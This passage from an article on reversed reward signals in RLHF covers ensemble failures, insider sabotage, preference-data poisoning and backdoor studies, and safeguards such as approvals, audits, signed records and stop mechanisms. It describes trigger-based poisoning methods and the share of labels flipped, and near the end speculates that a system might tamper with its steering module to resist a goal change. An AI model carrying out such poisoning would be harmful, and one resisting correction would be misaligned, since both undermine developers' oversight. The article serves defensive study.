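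0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000102,

or roughly 1 in 10,000. Engineers call such a shared cause a common-cause failure. It makes a wrong majority 34 times more likely in this example, and extra models barely help.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
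| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 10,000 |

How the developer combines the scores also matters, because a single reversed model can reverse the average. Suppose two healthy models score a good output +1 and a bad one −1, while a model trained with a reversed optimiser scores them −3 and +3. The average is −0.33 for the good output and +0.33 for the bad one, while the median gives the correct scores of +1 and −1.

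Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between averaging reward models' scores and taking the median, but the models they combined were all working correctly. Preference training determines only the differences between a model's scores, so medians are meaningless until the models share a common zero. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

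Disagreement between the models can expose one reversed model, but not a reversal they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error common to all judges. If every judge scores an output 2, its true quality may be 2, or it may be −2 with every judge scoring it 4 points too high. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so only evidence from outside the group, such as an anchor set, can decide between them.

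Reward models often share mistakes even when their training isn't reversed. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of groups, each with five reward models. In one kind, the models came from separate pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. In the other, they shared one pretrained model and differed only in the seed for the final training. On Reddit summaries, outputs selected by the separately pretrained groups beat those of an untuned policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other groups and 85.3% for single reward models. The models in both kinds of group still shared some errors. Policies trained with these groups put about half of their chat answers into list form, although only about 8% of the labeled answers were lists, and the policies' summaries doubled in length.

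Shared errors are also common among the newest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between the mistakes of language models that judge pairs of responses. They convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

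It is less clear whether using judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

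These correlations concern difficult comparisons, so we can't use them to estimate what share of sign errors have a common cause. That share depends mainly on how the developer builds the models. Three reward models trained by the same code on the same label file will all be reversed if the labels in that file are swapped, even if their random seeds differ. Some groups also share a network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that save computing time by giving one shared network several final layers, one for each voter. Damage to the shared network would affect every vote.

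When several reward models vote, the developer should train them separately so that a single error is less likely to reverse them all. Each could have its own batch of labels, its own program for reading them and its own loss code, and one of the models could be a language model that follows a written instruction. These measures don't prevent a reversal after the vote, because the program that trains the policy still receives a single combined score and can negate it.

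## Sabotage by people with access to the training system

A saboteur can deliberately introduce any error that a programmer might make by accident, and can hide it where nobody is likely to look. A random bit flip has almost no chance of hitting the one value that reverses a training run, but someone who works on the system may already know where that value is.

The participant who suggested error-correcting memory in the 2020 online discussion, writing as Dach, also proposed a requirement that is much harder to meet: nobody should be able to flip the sign of an AI system's goal, or the direction of its reward model's updates, even if several researchers on the project try to. Dach later explained that this was something developers should aim for, not a prediction that they would achieve it.

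No system can prevent sabotage if everyone with authority over a training run colludes, because nobody is left to object. A developer can instead choose a number, s, and build the system so that no group of s people can reverse the training on their own. Every change then needs approval from more than s people, the run must use exactly the files they approved, and the machines must carry out the calculations in those files. Someone other than the approvers must also test whether the approved system trains in the right direction, because honest approvers make mistakes.

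### What an insider can change

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to part of the training system, including contractors and software suppliers. An insider's motive matters less for defence than what they can change.

| What the person can change | Possible result | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reversed preferences on one subject or throughout a file | Hidden anchor pairs in every batch; several labelers for each pair |
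| Labeling instructions | Honest labelers pick the worse output | Hidden anchor pairs; review of the page that labelers see |
| Code | A wrong sign at any of the eight places | Several reviewers; a short trial run |
| Configuration | A reversed setting in correct code | The same review as for code |
| Stored models | A reversed reward model in place of the tested one | Signed fingerprints of the weights |
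| The tests | A reversed model that passes | Separate custody of the tests |

A single edit to the labeling instructions can reverse the labels from every honest labeler who reads them, and those labelers will still agree with one another. The instructions are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary text, but developers should review changes to them as strictly as changes to the code.

### Two documented cases

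ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern was on an advertising technology team and was fired that August.

The size of the damage is in dispute. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, puts it at $10 million. ByteDance denied that the damage exceeded that sum or that the interference had affected a training system with thousands of GPUs, as dig.watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports. The company added that its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. The target was a research project, according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires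 intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. ByteDance confirmed that it fired the intern, but the sabotage remains the company's allegation.

The other case concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each user's message. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

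xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks on employees and began publishing the prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February. Anyone on X could see Grok's odd answers, but only xAI's word supports the claim that the change was unauthorized. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, the company didn't say what had happened to the people involved.

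The ByteDance and Grok cases are relevant because both companies blamed people inside the organisation, and because someone bypassed xAI's review process. Neither case was a reward reversal, though. ByteDance's account doesn't mention one, and the change to Grok affected its instructions, not its training. The change to Grok was also unusually easy to notice. Users would have far fewer clues if the reversal were limited to one subject in the training data.

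### Scattered and concentrated changes to labels

How much harm a given number of false labels can do depends mainly on where they are. Suppose that a label counts as +1 if the labeler preferred output A and −1 if the labeler preferred output B. If 80% of labelers prefer A, the average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If someone then flips each label with probability ε, the average becomes

(1 − ε) · 0.6 + ε · (−0.6) = (1 − 2ε) · 0.6.

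Random label flips at rate ε therefore leave 1 − 2ε of the original signal. The signal vanishes at ε = 1/2 and reverses only above it.

A saboteur who flips labels at random would have to flip more than 50,000 out of 100,000 to reverse the ranking a reward model learns from them. But if 1,000 of the labels concern medicine, flipping just over 500 of those is enough to reverse the medical ranking, and flipping all 1,000 reverses it at full strength. Flipping 1,000 labels at random across the whole set would weaken the signal by only 2%.

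A secret trigger phrase works like a very narrow subject, because the saboteur may have supplied every label for the prompts that contain it. Casper and colleagues had considered it unclear whether such an attack was feasible. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested it in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and, in a small share of them, added a trigger to the prompt and marked the more harmful output as better.

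Changing 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 25% that a complete reversal would give. With 4% changed, accuracy fell to about 30%, close to a complete reversal. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10% changed, so testing without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

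The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had to change about 5% of the comparisons before the trigger reliably made the trained policy produce harmful text. They attribute this to the two stages of RLHF, since a malicious labeler can mislabel the outputs that train the reward model but cannot choose or label what the policy writes later. SPY Lab's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, a summary from the researchers' own group, reports that about 3% was enough for a single harmful topic and calls the rates needed to corrupt the policy "likely impractical". That judgment is reasonable for one labeler among hundreds, but not for a contractor who supplies a tenth of the labels or an employee who can edit the finished file.

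*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) examines a different kind of insider, the supplier of the training software. In its scenario, a developer wants to reduce hate speech, but the software secretly reverses the comparisons that involve it. These made up a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons in the experiment. Reversing all of them lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. If a quarter of the test pairs also involved hate speech, completely reversing the first model's choices on those pairs would have lowered its accuracy to about 58%.

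A developer could easily attribute a drop of three to seven points to difficult data. But the policies trained with these reward models shifted towards text that a correctly trained reward model scored lower. Entezami and Naseh saw a clear change even when the software reversed only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs, about 6% of all pairs. Their policies all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the results were judged by a reward model rather than by people, so the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large system.

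A saboteur who carefully chooses which labels to flip needs to flip fewer of them. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. Across three models and two datasets, policies trained on those labels with DPO gave answers 25% to 163% longer than normal. With 8–30% fewer flips, the answers were still 27% to 127% longer than normal, although on one of the datasets the effect was weaker than with the original attack. On a third, much smaller dataset, Kusaka and colleagues could not reduce the number of flips.

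This wasn't a reversal either, because longer answers aren't the opposite of what people want. But the result means that a developer deciding how many labels to accept from people it doesn't trust will underestimate the risk if it only counts the labels. Kusaka and colleagues calculate that k untrusted labels can move a reward model much further than k arbitrary flips would, especially if the dataset is large compared with the number of internal features the model uses.

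Other studies report even smaller shares. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on finding suspicious preference pairs through a reward model's internal features, cites earlier work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. It also cites a study that planted a hidden trigger in DPO-trained models with 0.5% poisoned data, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a policy through RLHF. The difference may be because DPO has no second stage in which the effect could fade, but the studies also used different models, data and measures of success.

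There are also results on when sabotage must fail. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed attackers who add false comparisons to an existing dataset. The number required grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, according to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, who derived a similar limit for flipped labels in a simplified form of DPO. To make training settle on a particular policy, a saboteur has to cancel the slope that the correct labels produce there. Each flip changes that slope by at most 2β, so the saboteur needs at least

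(length of the slope) ÷ 2β

flips. If the slope has a length of 1,000 and β is 0.1, that is 5,000 flips. A policy that differs more from the correct one usually has a larger slope and so requires more flips. The formula gives only a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. It is useful to a defender as a guarantee: a contractor who supplies 4,000 labels can't bring about that outcome by flipping them.

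### Defences for preference data

A simple defence, suggested by Rando and Tramèr, is to have different people write the prompts and judge the outputs. In the dataset they used, one person did both, so a single labeler could plant a trigger and supply false labels for it. Training the policy on prompts that didn't come from the labelers should also help, because Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on the same prompts appearing in both reward-model training and policy training.

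Developers can also collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. Suppose that 5% of the labelers collude and the system assigns pairs at random. The chance that at least two of the three labelers for a given pair are colluders is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Taking a majority vote of three contractors on each comparison triples the cost of labeling, and a single colluder can still decide the vote when the honest contractors disagree. Random assignment matters as much as the number of votes, because colluders who can choose their subjects could form a majority in one of them. Limiting each contractor's share of every subject, as well as of the whole dataset, also prevents this.

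A third approach limits the effect of false labels without having to identify them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that at most K labels are false. They calculate how much flipping each pair's label would change the training, then remove the K pairs with the largest possible effect or give them less weight.

One test of removing preference pairs used 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate chosen to be severe rather than realistic. The test measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on correct labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the false labels were on the pairs with the largest effect, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing pairs gave only a small benefit against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy. It reduced the distance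 from 0.130 to 0.118, with the same additional penalty on large policy changes applied in both cases.

The method also throws away good data. When fewer than about 20% of labels were false, this loss could outweigh the benefit. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds if there are more false labels than the developer assumed. The method also can't detect a complete reversal, because the size of a pair's possible effect doesn't depend on which output the label favours. If someone swaps every label in the file, the method removes the same pairs as before and trains on the rest, all of them reversed.

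### How many people must approve a change

The usual protection for code, configuration and instructions is to require several people to approve each change. Suppose n people can review changes, a change needs q approvals, and up to s of the reviewers collude. If q were s or less, the colluders could approve a reversal by themselves, so q must be at least s + 1. The other n − s reviewers must also be able to pass a good change if all s colluders refuse to approve it, so n − s must be at least q. Therefore, n must be at least 2s + 1.

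With these numbers, every approved change has the approval of at least one honest reviewer, but that reviewer may miss the reversal. The colluders contribute s approvals and need one more, which can come from any of the s + 1 honest reviewers. If each honest reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing a wrong sign, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9^(s + 1).

| Colluders | Reviewers | Approvals required | Chance that a reversal passes |
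|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 34% |

Larger panels are more vulnerable to inattention because they give colluders more honest reviewers to choose from. Requiring one more approval than the minimum helps a lot. With two colluders on a panel of six and four approvals required, the reversal passes only if at least two of the four honest reviewers miss it, which has about a 5% chance of happening.

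Another option is to suspend a change whenever any reviewer objects. A reversal then gets through only if every honest reviewer misses it. With two colluders and three honest reviewers, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Colluders could obstruct good changes by objecting to everything, but if the developer settles each objection with a short trial run on anchor pairs, a false objection only delays a change.

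All these figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, but the mistakes may not be independent, because a wrong sign that looks natural to one experienced programmer will often look natural to the next. Refactors like the one behind the 2019 reversal are especially risky because reviewers have little reason to recheck the mathematics.

The approval requirement also has to apply to everyone, because an administrator who can switch it off needs no colluders. Changes to the list of reviewers, the number of approvals and the software that enforces them should need the same approvals as changes to the training code. xAI has admitted that someone circumvented its review, which shows that having a written rule is not enough.

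Language models now write much of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which makes independent reviewers harder to count. If one copy of a model writes a change and two more copies approve it, the developer has the equivalent of one opinion, because the copies tend to miss the same errors. Different models are better, but in measurements by Hossain and colleagues, three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A person who controls a model's instructions may also control its verdicts. A cautious developer would count all copies of one model, together with whoever instructs them, as a single reviewer, and would require human approval for the few lines of code that set a sign.

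### Repeating random training steps

Even after the files are approved, someone who runs the training could use different code or replace some of the updates. An auditor can check for this by repeating randomly selected training steps on separate machines. For each step, the auditor takes the weights and optimiser state from just before it, runs the approved code on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with those from the original run.

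If an audit selects each step with a 1% chance, its chance of including at least one of n falsified steps is 1 − 0.99^n. This is 99.3% for 500 falsified steps and only 1% for a single one, but a single reversed step does little damage because the correct steps after it push the model back. The right audit rate depends on how few steps could do lasting harm. In the simplified example of the reversed optimiser, it took 113 updates to turn a score gap of 2 into one of −2. If 113 steps were falsified, a 1% audit would have a 68% chance of including at least one of them, and a 4% audit would have a 99% chance.

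The saboteur must not know in advance which steps the auditor will repeat. The training machine should therefore record a fingerprint of its weights after every step, before someone else runs a lottery to decide whether to audit that step. If the step is selected, the machine saves the full weights from before and after it. This keeps storage low because only about 1% of the steps are selected.

Checking whole blocks of steps is simpler but much less likely to detect falsified steps. Many training runs save their weights only occasionally, say every 100 steps, so an auditor might prefer to repeat 1% of the blocks between saves. But 500 consecutive falsified steps may fill only five blocks, and the auditor would have about a 5% chance of selecting at least one of them, despite repeating as many steps as before.

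It is hard to make the two calculations agree exactly, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. This hardly matters for detecting a reversal, because rounding changes an update far less than a reversal does. In RLHF, the auditor also needs the outputs that the policy generated during the step and has to score them again with the approved reward model. Otherwise, the auditor would not notice false scores.

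If the approved code contains a wrong sign, or the approved label file has two columns swapped, the auditor's machines will reproduce the reversal and the audit will pass. Repeating training steps therefore protects against sabotage by people who run the training, but not by those who write or approve the code and label files.

### Signed records and custody of the anchor set

Signed records make it possible to check that the machines use what people approved. They combine two standard tools, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Changing one label in a million produces a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved that fingerprint, and anyone can check the signature without knowing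 the key.

Before a run starts, reviewers sign the fingerprints of the label files, labeling instructions, code, configuration and reward model weights. The training program compares these with the fingerprints of the files it has loaded and does not start if one differs or lacks enough signatures. This stops someone from swapping in a reversed reward model after the real one has passed its tests. If each entry in the record also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones, and comparing the record with a copy held outside the team will reveal the change.

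The program that checks the signatures should run on a machine that the training team can't change, because anyone who can edit the program can make it accept anything.

A file whose labels were swapped before signing can still carry a valid signature, because signatures, like error-correcting memory, only guard against later changes. To reduce this risk, the developer can have the labeling website record each judgment in words, such as "the labeler preferred the reply that begins …", and sign it together with both outputs when the labeler makes it. If a later program reverses the labels when converting these judgments to zeros and ones, an auditor can compare the labels with the signed judgments and determine the correct ones.

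The people who keep the anchor set should have no authority over labels, code or models, because anyone who can edit both the anchor set and the reward model can reverse both, and the test will still pass. They should also keep part of the set secret, since a saboteur who had seen all the anchor pairs could train a model that ranks those pairs correctly and reverses the rest. They should run the test themselves on a signed copy of the reward model.

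The custodian might also be the saboteur. To guard against this, a developer can have two custodians write separate anchor sets and require the reward model to pass both tests. One dishonest custodian then can't make a reversed model pass, because it would still fail the other custodian's test. A dishonest custodian can still make a good model fail, but the model will pass the other test, which gives the developer reason to doubt the failure.

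### What security standards require

Official standards already contain most of these controls, although they were not written with reversed rewards in mind. SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes separation of duties and "dual authorization", which requires two authorised people for a sensitive action or change. It advises organisations to consider rotating the people who give dual authorization, to make collusion harder. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, requires two trusted people to agree to every change at its highest level for source code. In May 2025, US security agencies and their foreign partners published guidance on data for AI systems that recommends digital signatures for approved changes to datasets.

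Two-person rules correspond to s = 1. They stop one saboteur if the second person is honest and attentive, but two colluders can satisfy the rule themselves. Dach's standard is stricter because it requires safeguards to withstand several colluding researchers.

Standards specific to advanced AI have focused on theft. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights. From the third level upwards, a developer should be able to withstand insiders who try to steal the weights. Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, and its listed measures included two-person authorisation for access to model weights and tighter change management. However, this level of security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, a group Anthropic defined to include people who had, or could request, access to the systems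 that process the weights.

Measures against theft only partly protect against a reversal. Limits on how much data can leave a building are useless against someone who changes a minus sign and copies nothing. Requiring two people to access the weights makes it harder to replace a stored reward model, but it doesn't protect the label files or the labeling instructions, which many more people can usually edit. A developer that already has these measures could extend them to these files with little extra work, since the signatures, approval rules and access logs would work the same way.

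## Noticing a reversal and stopping the run in time

Tests, signatures and approval rules mostly catch errors before a run starts. If a wrong sign gets past them, training rewards the wrong outputs from the first batch, and somebody has to notice and stop the run. In the 2019 GPT-2 run, nobody noticed until training had finished.

### The stop cord

OpenAI suggested afterwards that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the outcome, by letting any labeler stop the training. In a Toyota factory, a worker who sees a defect can pull a cord without asking a manager. This calls a supervisor, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem quickly.

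A mechanism for stopping the run helps only if someone is reading the policy's current output, either as an online labeler or as a separate reader. Online labels alone wouldn't have corrected the fault. Labelers picking the best of four explicit texts would have made the reward model better at identifying the texts people dislike most, and the policy, trained on the reversed reward, would have learned to write worse ones.

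A simple version of the cord is a fifth button, labeled "none of these is acceptable", and a program that pauses the run if labelers press it for at least 10 of the last 50 prompts. If they normally press it for 2% of prompts, any given group of 50 has about a 1 in 20 million chance of triggering a false pause. In a run like the one in 2019, they would press it for almost every prompt.

Someone also has to be awake to notice a reversal, but developers have good reason to train through the night because computing time is expensive. One solution is to make the run pause by default, say every 100 batches, until a person has read 20 outputs and confirmed that they look right. OpenAI's online system already paused the policy when labeling fell behind, so adding this check would have needed little new code.

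Reading a few outputs is enough to catch a complete reversal but not a narrow one. If a reversal affects only medical questions, these make up 2% of prompts, and half of the affected answers are visibly bad, 1% of all outputs show the fault. A person who reads 100 random outputs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer, and reading 300 raises the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the reader can recognise a bad medical answer.

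Giving every labeler the power to stop a run leads to false alarms. If 50 labelers are at work around the clock and each wrongly stops the run once in 1,000 hours, there will be 1.2 false alarms a day. If a researcher needs ten minutes to look at the samples and restart the run, the developer loses less than 1% of the training time. A malicious labeler could stop the run more often, but would only cause delay. The larger danger is that labelers become unwilling to stop a run because someone scolded them for a false alarm.

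After stopping the run, the developer needs a saved version of the model from before the fault. If the fault began at step 730 and the program saves the model every 100 steps, the developer needs the version from step 700. Many programs delete old versions to save space, so every remaining copy may be bad by the time anyone notices the fault. The developer also has to restore the optimiser's running averages, because the current ones would carry some of the reversed gradients into the next updates. The developer should then test the restored model on anchor pairs, in case the fault began earlier than it seems.

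Correcting the sign and continuing to train the reversed policy is a poor substitute, because training can reinforce only the outputs that the policy produces. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the fully reversed policy gives the pleasant answer only about once in 450 attempts (0.2%), so training would rarely have a chance to reinforce it.

### What the training signals would show

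A program can monitor a run continuously, usually by tracking the average reward, the KL divergence and the quality of sample outputs. In the same three-answer example, the reference model's average score is 0.46. Correct training raises it to 0.88, while negating the scores before they reach the policy lowers it to −3.9.

However, the developer sees this fall only if the program logs the scores before negating them. If it logged the numbers that the optimiser receives, they would rise from −0.46 to 3.9, and the run would look very successful. Swapped labels produce the same misleading rise, because the reward model itself then gives the vile answer the highest score.

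The KL divergence can help reveal a reversal. It reaches 0.33 in the correct run and 4.4 in the reversed one, because the vile answer was rare under the reference model and the policy has to move far from that model to make it common. This difference disappears if the program adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, as in OpenAI's style tasks. A reversed run would then push β higher than usual, so the developer should watch β instead.

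| Fault | Score as it leaves the reward model | KL divergence | Sample outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score negated on its way to the policy | Falls | Often higher than usual | Fluent and bad |
| Swapped labels | Rises as usual | Often higher than usual | Fluent and bad |
| Whole reward negated, including the KL penalty | Unpredictable | Keeps growing | Gibberish |
| KL penalty alone negated | Unpredictable | Keeps growing | Gibberish |
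| Labels swapped for one subject | Rises almost as usual | Almost normal | Bad on that subject |

A reversed optimiser on the reward model would normally show up earlier, in the reward model's own loss.

Sample outputs are the only reliable sign of swapped labels. A language model can follow a written instruction to choose the better of the policy's and the reference model's outputs for each prompt. The policy should win about half the comparisons at the start and more as training goes on. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 35% is strong evidence that something is wrong.

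Two quick calculations on every batch would locate many sign errors, though neither detects swapped labels. The program can compute the correlation between the scores the reward model outputs and the scores the optimiser receives, which turns negative if something negates the scores in between. It can also measure how much each update changed the probability of the outputs in the batch. Outputs with high rewards should on average have become more likely, and if they became less likely, the error is in the advantage or the policy's optimiser.

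### A study of automatic failure management

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, tested how well a program can recognise a failing run from such signals. They studied reinforcement fine-tuning, their term for reinforcement learning on a model that has already had its main training. Across 768 runs on a small arithmetic task, they introduced 16 types of fault, which were obvious in 320 runs and subtle in 448. They also made 11 normal runs.

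The detector learns from normal runs how the reward, KL divergence, variety of outputs (entropy), returns and text quality usually develop. It raises an alarm when a new run departs from that pattern by more than a threshold. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty runs that the detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Family | Faults | F1, obvious | F1, subtle |
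|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated reward; suppressed reward; exploiting flaws in the reward | 87% | 75% |
| Generation | Empty, repetitive, very short or very long outputs | 75% | 73% |
| Optimisation | Runaway KL divergence; frozen updates; loss of variety | 98% | 76% |
| Credit assignment | Wrong predictions of reward; unstable advantages; delayed reward credited to the wrong step | 53% | 71% |
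| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls; corrupted observations; episodes that end wrongly | 91% | 59% |

Across all families, the detector flagged 79% of the runs with obvious faults and 59% of those with subtle ones, with F1 scores of 88% and 74%. These scores are hard to interpret because there were so few normal runs. A program that called every run faulty would have had an F1 score of 98% on the obvious faults. The published percentages imply one false alarm in each test. One false alarm in 11 normal runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 40%, and at 40% a developer would soon ignore the alarms.

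None of the 16 faults is a reversal. The closest is probably the policy that exploits flaws in the reward, because its reward also rises while its output gets worse. A reversed reward would be easy to add as a seventeenth fault, and Zhang and colleagues have released their code and data.

The detector depends heavily on its examples of normal training. Without them, it flagged only 12% of the runs with obvious faults and 1% of those with subtle ones. If the code already had the wrong sign when the developer recorded these examples, a reversed run will match them. The developer should therefore use anchor pairs to confirm that the example runs trained in the right direction.

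Automatic repair worked less well than detection. When a language model read the diagnosis and changed the training settings, the severity score fell in 46% of cases. The median change was an increase of about 6% overall and 63% for reward faults. Changing settings also can't remove a minus sign from the code. If a reversal is suspected, the program should pause the run and alert a person.

### The argument that someone would notice

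In 2020, a forum user named Anirandis asked how likely a much more capable system with a bug like the one in the GPT-2 run would be to cause a catastrophe worse than extinction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people would turn the system off, because it wouldn't learn fast enough to stop them. He estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed.

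His argument depends on four premises:

1. A reversal shows early, while the system is still weak.
2. A weak system can't hide it, because deception takes skills that it hasn't yet learned.
3. People are watching the run.
4. They can stop it.

Shah had made sign errors many times, and the system had usually just failed to learn, which supports the idea that a reversal gives early warning. He expected such errors to happen again, but without large effects on the world.

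The GPT-2 run doesn't fit the argument as well as he suggested. He wrote that OpenAI had turned the system off, but by OpenAI's account the researchers found the problem only after training had finished. The symptom appeared early and GPT-2 could not have hidden it, but nobody was watching, so people were protected more by the system's weakness than by their own vigilance.

GPT-2 had learned to write from web text before any reward model scored it, and every system trained with RLHF has a similar head start. Shah considered a very capable system into which someone inserts a finished goal. He thought a reversal could be dangerous there but seriously doubted that developers would build AI that way. RLHF falls between that case and training a system that starts out knowing nothing. The knowledge comes first, but the reward changes the model's behaviour gradually, which leaves time to notice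 a reversal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and became known for his AI forecasts, gave a higher estimate. He would have said about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but Shah's argument lowered that to about 1 in 30,000. He reasoned mainly that a reversal had already happened at least once, in an important system at a major AI company. He expected people to pay more attention in future but thought this would reduce the probability only about tenfold.

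He also listed ways the premises might fail. An important system might learn faster than expected, or the people in charge might be grossly negligent. Training might never pass through a stage where the system has the wrong goal but is too weak to hide it. An unlucky coincidence might keep people from noticing the error. Still, he thought that someone would probably catch it in time, and that preventing it was much easier than the general problem of giving AI the right goals.

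The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 33, but Shah assumed that the reversal had already happened, while Kokotajlo seems to have meant the overall chance of such a catastrophe. If one important system in ten trained on a reversed reward, an overall chance of 1 in 30,000 would mean a chance of 1 in 3,000 for each reversed system. The real disagreement would then be much larger, and one published accident isn't enough evidence to settle it.

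Kokotajlo and Shah also disagreed about what to do. Kokotajlo thought the remedy would take little effort, since checking the code more carefully would catch most such errors. Shah replied that somebody would have to persuade the people who write the code to do this, and that warning them about catastrophes from a sign error might mainly convince them that concerns about AI risk are crazy.

### Why several checks can fail together

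Anirandis later suggested that automatic checks and extremely careful developers would catch such errors. Gwern Branwen replied that many organisations have such safeguards, and that all of them sometimes fail. Given enough time, they sometimes fail at the same time, which is how disasters happen in complex systems.

He had already warned that people may not have long to react. As he recalled, DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, needed only about two hours of training. On a larger cluster, he suggested, someone could commit a faulty change, take a short break and return too late to stop the run.

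Anirandis answered that a sign error before release would have to get past every automatic check and also go unnoticed throughout training, which seemed unlikely for a fault that makes a system do the opposite of what people want. A complete reversal is easier to see than most bugs, which makes each check more reliable, but it doesn't make the checks independent. The average reward on the dashboard, the automatic alarm and the daily report may all use the same log, and if the program negates the scores before logging them, all three will show a healthy run. Spending ten minutes reading the policy's text is more valuable than adding another chart, because a person reading the text doesn't depend on the log.

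### Whether the reversal starts early or late

Another participant in the 2020 discussions worked through several cases for an AI system built like a brain. In this design, a large module learns from scratch and does the thinking, while a smaller module with built-in rules steers it with rewards.

A system whose rewards are reversed from the start probably never becomes capable, because rewards also guide what it learns. A baby's brain, for instance, treats human speech as worth attention and so learns to model speech rather than birdsong. A system with reversed rewards would neglect what it most needed to learn, and if it learned anyway, it would misbehave in obvious ways long before it understood much. Language models lack this protection because they learn most of what they know by predicting text, without a reward model.

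If the steering reverses when the system is already capable, the change is gradual. The commenter compared it to a person who has always loved beer and one day finds that it tastes awful, and who would stop drinking it but also wonder why. Each reward might change only one or two of perhaps 100,000 learned values, so for a while the system would keep most of its old goals. It might shut itself down, email its programmers or interfere with the steering module to avoid becoming something it still regarded as a monster. The commenter suggested building such systems to stop and alert a person whenever they feel strongly torn.

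Anirandis wondered whether the new rewards might override what the policy had already learned. For RLHF, that seems the safer assumption, because the optimiser updates the weights regardless of what the policy writes, and an objection in its output has no effect unless somebody reads it.

The commenter's remaining case was a sudden flip in the learned goals themselves. In a brain-like design, the same mechanism marks both final goals and useful steps towards them, so the system would start to find good ideas unpleasant and become ineffective. The commenter offered all this as brainstorming and agreed that none of it was a firm guarantee.

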